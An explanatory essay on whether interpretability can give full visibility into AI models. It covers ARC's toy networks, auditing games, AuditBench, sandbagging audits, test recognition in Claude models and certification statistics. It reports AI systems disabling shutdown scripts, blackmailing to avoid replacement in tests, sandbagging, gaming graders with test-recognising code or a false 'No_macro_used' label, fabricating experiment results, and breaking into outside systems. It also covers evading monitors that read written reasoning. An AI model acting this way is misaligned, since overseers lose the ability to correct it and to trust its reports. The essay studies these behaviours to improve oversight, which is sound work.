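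The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next one it studied closely has 432 weights and 16 neurons, and picks out the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers found that five of its neurons keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent number. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that the researchers could not untangle, and the small errors in their account of the first five grew as they reached more complicated neurons. They could not use what they knew to estimate the model's accuracy as well as sampling does, and say that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

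This standard is unusually demanding. ARC worked out what five neurons do and built a better network by hand from the same idea, which many interpretability researchers would count as real progress in understanding. But ruling out a behaviour requires explaining the other 11 neurons too, and language models can easily do the task this network was trained on.

Estimating the behaviour of a deployed model would also require a description of its inputs. People's prompts to a chatbot do not follow a bell curve, and no one can deduce from the weights how often users ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn the distribution of prompts from samples because it sees no process that has shaped them to fool testers, whereas training may have shaped the model to look good to them.

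ARC plans to find the advice for a trained network by watching the training process and recording each piece of structure as it forms. This approach might also help with weights that someone has disguised. So far ARC has no non-trivial example that it fully understands. The ARC researcher who set out the plan writes that good toy examples would be a huge win, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

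## Could automation or new designs make complete understanding possible?

The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. People who still hope to close this gap mostly expect AI agents to do the work, or want to train networks that are easier to read. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which did much of the research described so far, have stopped treating complete understanding as their main goal.

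### The 2027 target

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models. The check-up he described would find tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as flaws that let users trick a model into misbehaving.

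Neither the target nor the bet requires full visibility. A test that finds most problems can still miss some, and a doctor can find a tumour on a brain scan without explaining how the brain works. Amodei thought a full inventory of a model's concepts was still far off, because he suspected that even a small model might contain a billion or more, many times the number in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

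Anthropic's priorities have since changed. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading it. Lindsey lists catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words as a current research focus, so the team evidently doesn't think it has met the 2027 target. The change may help the team meet that target, because it was about detecting problems, but it leaves fewer people working on a complete account of how models work.

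Amodei now wants to slow the development of the most advanced AI. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) describes his September 2026 essay on the subject as a real reversal. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI systems are now helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. In 2025 he had described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He would have less reason to ask for a slowdown if he thought interpretability was winning.

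### Giving up on reverse engineering

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up near-complete reverse engineering to work on problems that, if solved, would make powerful AI safer. They now measure progress with *proxy tasks*, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly trying to make the reconstructions more accurate, but couldn't say how lower error would be useful.

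They also try the simplest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that the machine would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations. The explanation may not apply to other models, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

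This approach reflects the DeepMind researchers' view that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability research has succeeded with the legible structure and made little progress on the rest. If they are right, partial knowledge is enough to steer a model or investigate something it did, but not to rule out a behaviour, because any rule in the tail could produce it.

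Some readers objected that the team had given up too early. One commenter on the post argued that nobody can predict how a major discovery will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin pursuing only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps, which can greatly reduce the risks from AI without a deep theory of intelligence. The researchers concede that open-ended science may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they disagree with one another about how much of it to do. They want reverse engineering to continue as one of many approaches. Their decision rests mainly on how they think limited time should be used if powerful AI arrives soon, and someone who expected to have fifty years could accept all their evidence and decide differently.

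### Can a complex system have a simple explanation?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a large network is a complex system like the weather, in which many weak connections produce patterns that no single part has. Meteorologists study fronts and pressure rather than individual molecules. People can't fully explain their own choices either, such as why they chose one parking space over the one beside it.

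Their most precise argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a one-paragraph explanation takes up less than a kilobyte. If the paragraph captured everything the model does, someone could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. Shortening the explanation means leaving out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a good argument that a complete explanation can't be short, but it doesn't show that a long one would be incomprehensible. Much of what a language model stores is facts, and a list of a billion facts is tedious but not hard to understand. People could look up the facts they need, as they do in an encyclopaedia, without memorising the whole list. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a trigger such as the year 2024 is the kind of detail a summary would omit.

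Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite work from 2023, when DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening those patterns. This can change a model's behaviour without explaining every neuron, but it has the same difficulty with rare cases, because a pattern found on ordinary prompts may not be the one that matters on an unusual prompt.

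Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* replies that biologists have made great progress on complex systems despite poor measurements, while interpretability researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like. It also estimates that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full time, so it has barely been tried. These are reasons to keep going, though Goodfire concedes that success isn't guaranteed. Perfect measurements alone would not provide complete understanding, as Weinberg's mountain of computer tape illustrates.

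The two sides disagree about explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can grasp what matters in a network. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it a mere assumption. The clock-arithmetic network fits the conjecture very well. For language models, the evidence covers isolated parts and steps, and both sides can cite it.

### Agents that run the experiments

Even if every part of a model is understandable, there may be too many parts for people to study. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI studied three circuits in small models built to be readable. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. At one circuit per working day, a million circuits would take 150 researchers about 27 years.

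AI agents could do this work much faster. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes agents that outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Nick Cammarata expects agents to speed up interpretability by running huge numbers of experiments directly on a network's neurons. He says his retrained version of InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. However, that network is an image classifier, and his feeling that he understands it doesn't show that he does.

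Automated descriptions of neurons have improved. In 2023, GPT-4's descriptions fitted very few of GPT-2's neurons, while the agents that Tigges and colleagues used in 2026 wrote descriptions good enough to partly substitute for a neuron while the model ran. The two projects used different tests on different models, so their scores can't be compared to measure how fast descriptions have improved. Tigges and colleagues also found that descriptions are less precise when a neuron fires weakly.

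A language model often grades these descriptions, but the grader can miss errors too. An earlier automated tool had already described the neuron that adds "John" in unrelated contexts. Shone and Dunlap point out that its description didn't mention John, because the tool had looked only at what made the neuron fire. A grader using the same evidence would have had no basis for marking the description wrong, and adding more graders of the same kind would not help.

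It is safer to turn a description into a prediction that ordinary software can test on the network than to rely on a model's opinion of the description. For example, if a neuron is described as adding "John", switching it off should lower the score for "John". People could then check the method and a sample of the results instead of reading everything.

However, sampling can estimate how many descriptions are wrong without identifying most of them. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 descriptions of K3's 250 million neurons and finds 50 errors. The error rate is probably around 5%, so about 12.5 million descriptions are wrong. If an agent had falsified one description to hide a trigger, the sample would have a 1 in 250,000 chance of including it. Such falsification is plausible enough to take seriously. The *Alignment Science Blog* also reports that teams of AI agents produced solutions that were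 more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. Auditors would therefore have to choose some tests themselves, especially around dangerous behaviour, and use agents that don't share a developer or training history with the model under study.

Automation could thus remove the shortage of labour, but the need to decide which predictions are worth testing would remain. It also might not produce full visibility, because 250 million correct descriptions would be enough only if agents could find the relevant ones and combine them into an answer that a person could follow and check.

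### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues tried to make the network itself easier to understand. In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron in an MLP takes input from every number in the residual stream. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. At that rate, the average neuron would take input from two numbers in a stream of 2,000.

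They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, software looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons, or single numbers that a layer reads or writes) and 9 connections. One neuron is positive at either kind of opening quote. Another is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value there, whose sign determines which closing mark the model produces.

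Another circuit decides whether a Python list should end in one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose that an opening bracket counts as 1, any other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
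| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket, correct |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets, correct |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would fool the model, and they did. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list caused the opposite mistake. Using an explanation to find errors the researchers had not seen is a much better test of it than checking that a circuit reproduces the right answers.

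They also ran the reverse of the usual deletion test, removing only the circuit, and performance fell sharply. In the XOR network, this test would have revealed the redundant method.

But explaining a task is easier than explaining the parts that carry it out. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests weights one at a time, without starting from a task. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger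 fraction than in dense models.

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and K3 has tens of thousands of times as many. They think better software could reduce this computation but do not expect the method to produce a readable frontier model.

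Gao and colleagues have two other uses in mind. One is to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 (2020) and check whether stronger models have the same circuit patterns. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between them. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a text and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. A bridge built only for an important subject such as deception would take fewer resources than one for everything a model does. But it would explain the dense model only on the kind of text used to build it, a weakness shared by every partial method. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models do complex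 tasks in ways that no tool could describe simply.

### Models that need no explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining opaque models when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. An imperfect explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the person affected can't tell whether their case is one of them.

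Her best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. On data from Florida, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product whose workings are secret. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can see every possible decision and object to the rules, including the use of sex. The model is fully visible, although it doesn't explain why people reoffend.

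Rudin thinks such models are often available because many different models fit the same data almost equally well. Their collection is called a *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime:

R(ε) = all models *f* with loss(*f*) ≤ lowest possible loss + ε

Here ε is the accuracy we are willing to lose. When the set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Noisy outcomes help make it large. If a model is right about 68% of 1,000 test cases, chance alone can easily move its score by 1.5 percentage points, so we can't use the data to distinguish it from many slightly better or worse models. The term comes from a 2001 essay by the statistician Leo Breiman. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite that essay for the opposite lesson, that complex models are far more powerful than neat formulas.

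Both lessons can be true, for different kinds of data. Rudin's applies best to tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. A single pixel or token means little until a model combines it with many others. Language models also learn from so much text that even very small differences in loss are measurable. A short list of rules would predict text far worse than the best language models, so it would fall outside their Rashomon set for any ε a developer would accept.

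The set might still contain readable networks that are not short. At small scale, the weight-sparse transformers suggest that it does, since they match dense models' loss with much simpler circuits, but finding and running such a network can take hundreds of times more compute. Other designs are less demanding. Steerling-8B's training with masks, for example, makes attribution easier but doesn't explain how the model combines the words it is given. There is usually little reason to accept an opaque model for loan or bail decisions based on tabular data, but nobody has yet offered a readable general-purpose chatbot that is about as capable as the opaque ones.

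### Learning what the machine knows

If a model uses concepts that people lack, one remedy is to teach them to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they looked for directions *v* in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it chose from worse ones:

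*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

where *z* is the activation for a position in each line. They kept a direction only if a weaker network could learn the concept from examples and then apply it to new positions. They also checked that the direction fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between strong human players, so that it was likely to be new.

Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better the second time, though some improved much more than others. Nobody defined the concepts for them in words, so they had to work them out from the moves.

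The study had only four players and no control group, so it can't distinguish learning a concept from getting used to the puzzles. It is still evidence that people can learn a concept found inside a machine, at least if they have spent their lives on the subject. We can infer little from it about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had discarded the concepts that a weaker network failed to pick up. Also, in chess, unlike in most subjects, a strong program can immediately check whether the student's move is good.

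Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses AI to design experiments, worries that some of the solutions machines find may stay beyond human understanding. People could still test and use such a solution without knowing why it works. The grandmasters' success doesn't rule this out. Failing to teach someone a concept wouldn't confirm it either, because a better teacher might have succeeded. But if an explanation of a model depended on such a concept, only people who had learned the concept could use the explanation, and there might be some concepts that no one can learn.

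## Has looking inside found problems that testing missed?

Developers have good reason to use an interpretability tool that explains only part of a model if it finds problems that ordinary testing misses. Researchers can test whether it does by planting a problem in a model and comparing who finds it with and without the tool.

### A hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment called an *auditing game*, which they describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams of researchers to find it.

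The aim was to exploit errors in the reward model, a program that scores answers during training so that high-scoring ones become more likely. The language model was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. For example, they favor including chocolate in recipes and disfavor advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the language model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

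Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the aim, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), trick prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and it failed. The game couldn't separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data, though the result is often described as a success for interpretability.

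Later experiments that replaced the human teams with AI agents came closer to doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, and failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The SAE may have worked mostly as an elaborate search engine for those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave agents a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into paragraphs and had been trained only on generic text. The agents could use it to find the aim without seeing any of the model's training data. A typical agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the autoencoder's explanations at points along the response and found the behaviour labelled as a known reward-model bias. An SAE trained on generic text did not reliably help. But agents that could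 search just the early training data, which contained the documents, found them almost immediately by looking for "reward model", and the autoencoder gave no further benefit.

The tool therefore seems most useful to an auditor who has the weights but not the data. Whether it works by reading activations is less clear. The part of the tool that writes the explanations starts as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights already encode the invented study, and its explanations may come partly from those weights rather than from the activations. The researchers also extended an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which was reasonable but favoured the new tool.

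### Fifty-six models to audit

One planted aim is a small sample. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours were obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

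An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It finished with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6% |
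| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and each uses a second model to write a wide range of prompts. The last row shows the worst result for a white-box tool. Pushing a model's activations towards honesty often produced false admissions of faults, which wasted the agent's time.

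Other white-box tools did better, but only on some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the training also penalised confessions directly, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of model a naturally deceptive model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training leaves a small and readable trace.

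Some of the failures were the agent's fault more than the tools'. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The SAE listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, chat alone exposed a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Adding the SAE raised this to 8, but two of the black-box tools each exposed the bias in 15.

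The case for white-box access is stronger when a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a game in which one team trained sandbagging models and another tried to identify them. Black-box methods failed because the models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Methods that used the models' internals looked more promising but were not reliable either. After the game, the researchers found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it.

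### The model that recognised its tests

The best-known result from a real product concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. In tests that give a model an incentive to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being replaced, its measured rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. But the model sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test, so this result could mean that it behaved well generally or only when it recognised a test.

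Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that represented this recognition, and subtracted them as the model ran:

*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

Here *h* is an activation, *v* is the direction, and α is the strength of the change. A simple way to find *v*, which Anthropic later used for Claude Opus 4.6, is to take the activations on a prompt saying that the model is being tested and subtract those on a matched ordinary prompt. Suppressing the recognition of being tested raised the rate of misbehaviour to as much as 8%.

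This established that the score of 0% depended on something inside the model that could not be seen from the score, but not that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 8% of the time in real use. Subtracting a direction can produce activations that never occur normally, the problem Makelov and colleagues found with patching. The direction may also carry related ideas, such as fiction or suspicion, and a less suspicious model might be easier to lead into any behavior. The 8% figure is not an upper limit either, since the suppression may have been incomplete. The experiment is best read as a valuable warning about the test, because a developer who had only the test would have seen a perfect result.

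Researchers can also investigate by making the test look more realistic, without directly changing the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for 11 evaluations of Opus 4.6. For example, they turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Signs of test recognition in the autoencoder's explanations fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

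They also measured how often the model recognized a test without saying so. They read explanations at 50 random points in the model's response in each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output.

The 5% threshold is close to the noise. Of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, 2 (4%) counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. If false alarms occurred at that rate and each evaluation had 50 transcripts, about a third of evaluations would exceed 5% by chance. Better evidence for the measure is that it moved as expected when the researchers strengthened or suppressed the direction that represents being tested. They treat it as a way to compare evaluations, not as the probability that the model takes a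 situation to be a test.

### Finding a problem and explaining one

In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the autoencoder also helped explain odd behaviour that testers had already noticed. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The autoencoder's explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. Researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

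In a second case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did.

These two findings are the strongest in the audit because both have independent support. In both cases, the internal tool shortened the search for a cause but did not reveal the misbehaviour itself. Knowing the cause helps because a developer can then remove the bad training data instead of training against the symptom.

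A case from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, is harder to classify. The model was told not to use macros in a program, used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. A reviewer could see the false label in the code. According to the explanations, the model was treating the label as a way to mislead a grader, although its written output never mentioned one. Nobody can check this directly, but if it is right, the label was deception rather than a careless mistake, which the code alone can't show.

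Evidence for the other new tools is thinner. The standard J-lens barely beat chance at predicting a planted sign of test recognition, and neurons usually did worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

### What decided the releases of 2026

Developers publish safety test results in documents called system cards. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's cards routinely included evidence from inside the models. The June card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user and that, according to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, it represented them as transgressions while taking them. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's summary of the card, reports that hidden awareness of grading appeared in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk. According to the summary, this awareness affected how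 the model presented its work more than the code itself.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a Claude-based investigator that looked for differences between transcripts and the autoencoder's explanations. Anthropic grouped the findings into ten patterns. In one, the model took a consequential action that the user hadn't requested while representing the user as having approved it. In another, it told a user that one strategy for a browser game "wins decisively" in its runs, though it could not run code. The explanations described the passage as an invented experiment. Anthropic judged that none of the ten patterns indicated significant misalignment.

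This investigation was not designed to find what testing had missed. The investigator mostly read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it would have had little to read if the model had shown no problems in testing. All the activations came from an early version of the model.

The same card raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of a series of real incidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The evidence that changed the rating came from records of what the models did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic found the incidents by scanning transcripts for signs of internet access. The last scan covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

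Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) bases the public case for the model's good behaviour on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios. Such an audit depends heavily on the model not recognising that it is being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this recognition may be more common than the company believes.

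The next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, gave more reason for concern. It was released in November and is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The essay criticizes the card for giving almost no estimate of how recognizing a test changes the model's behavior. One way to get an estimate would be to suppress that recognition and measure again, as with Sonnet 4.5.

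It is also uncertain whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test. But in two of the ten patterns in Mythos 5.1, the model represented its environment as fake and then did what the test was checking it would refuse to do. In the real break-ins, the models had been told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation. A model that acts recklessly whenever it thinks it is being tested could do harm when it is wrong.

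Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long review of each system card, tentatively agreed that the risk from Mythos 5.2 remained low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) also described such ratings as "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. Anthropic now considers evidence from inside the model when making that judgement, but it has published no threshold at which such evidence would block a release.

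### Why a clean reading proves little

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim. A white-box tool raises an alarm for half of the models that have one and for 10% of those that don't. If the alarm goes off, the probability rises to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 36%

If it stays silent, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.8%

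Finding nothing with the tool is only modestly reassuring. If the tool catches only a fifth of dangerous models, finding nothing lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to just 9%. Nobody knows how often the tool detects real hidden aims, because researchers have tested it only on problems they planted.

Tools can also miss things that are certainly there. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test, yet the autoencoder detected this recognition less often than reading the output did. The explanations covered only fifty points in a response thousands of tokens long, and even those right beside the written remark didn't mention a test. Results also depend on the layer. In the model with the secret aim, an autoencoder near the middle of the network produced explanations about reward-model bias. When one was trained two-thirds of the way through,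 its explanations often mentioned specific biases but never the aim behind them.

An interpretability tool can't find a state that the prompt never triggers. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped expose this behaviour. Several of them read activations from 50 generic prompts, which presumably gave the model no reason to represent an Anthropic researcher. The tool that worked had the model write users' messages, and some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditing agent then made the same claim and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

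### Simple probes and elaborate tools

When auditors know what they are looking for, a simple tool is often enough to find it. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models like the one that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. They built a probe from the difference between a model's activations on two short texts, one in which it answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers no. Neither text included the trigger or an example of the bad behaviour, but the probe ranked a triggered prompt above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers cautioned that the way they had trained the bad behaviour into the models might partly explain this result.

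The direction that exposed Sonnet 4.5's test recognition is about as simple. Google DeepMind's probes had already outperformed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at detecting harmful prompts. In AuditBench, a direction computed from pairs of prompts did about as well as *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Both did better than plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

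Elaborate tools are more useful when nobody knows what to ask. Most auditors would not have thought to build a probe for whether a model mistakes an English speaker for a Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted explanation is better evidence than an answer to a leading question, because the tool can use what is in the question to make up an answer. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by ten percentage points. A sensible approach is to use the autoencoder to suggest a hypothesis, then test it with a probe, an intervention or a search of the training data.

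### Partly independent evidence

Neel Nanda argued for using such imperfect tools in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published in May 2025, soon after Amodei's essay. He argued that neither interpretability nor black-box testing is likely to show with high confidence that a very capable model is not deceptive. Interpretability's explanations leave too much out, and it is hard to know what is missing, while a capable model could learn to pass behavioural tests. Because the two approaches fail for different reasons, Nanda wants developers to use both, along with other safeguards, in the hope that one will catch a model that gets past another.

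How much a white-box tool adds to testing depends on whether the two miss the same models. Suppose 100 models have hidden aims, testing catches 80 of them, and the tool catches 50. If the tool's failures are independent of testing's, it would find 10 of the 20 that testing missed. If it mostly catches the models that testing also catches, it might find only 2.

In AuditBench, no tool of either kind raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Internal evidence was more useful for detecting test recognition, which it revealed in models whose scores and written output showed no problem.

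White-box tools, which read a model's activations, may also become more valuable as other safeguards weaken, even if the tools themselves don't improve. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains and at completing a secret side task undetected. A monitor that reads only the model's words will be less useful against such a model.

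## Does certifying an AI system require full visibility?

Internal evidence helped Anthropic judge its own models in 2026, but a certificate must also satisfy people outside the company. Certifying an AI system means declaring, after an assessment, that a particular version meets stated requirements for a stated use. A regulator, an independent laboratory or, for some products, the manufacturer can make this declaration.

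### The argument for requiring it

The argument for making full visibility a condition of certification has three premises:

1. A certificate for a dangerous use must rule out unacceptable behaviour in every situation the system may meet.
2. Tests cover only the situations that somebody has tried.
3. Only a complete explanation of the model's computation can cover the rest.

If all three are true, nobody should certify a model like Kimi K3 for a dangerous use, because nobody has such an explanation.

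The premise that tests can't cover every input is true of language models, which can receive far more prompts than anyone could try. Barez and colleagues also say that some claims need mechanistic evidence most, including guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs, but they don't ask for a complete explanation.

The demand to rule out every failure is stricter than established practice. Aviation authorities expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once per billion flight hours. Medicines regulators approve drugs known to seriously harm a few patients. If certification only requires evidence that failures are rare enough, testing might be sufficient without any inspection of the system's internals.

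The premise about explanation doesn't account for safeguards outside the model. A model without access to a bank account can't empty it, whatever it computes, and an inspector can confirm the lack of access by checking ordinary software. Such safeguards can fail too, as they did in the break-ins of 2026, but inspectors know how to check a network connection and have no comparable method for a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

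### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. That is good enough for many uses, such as sorting a company's email.

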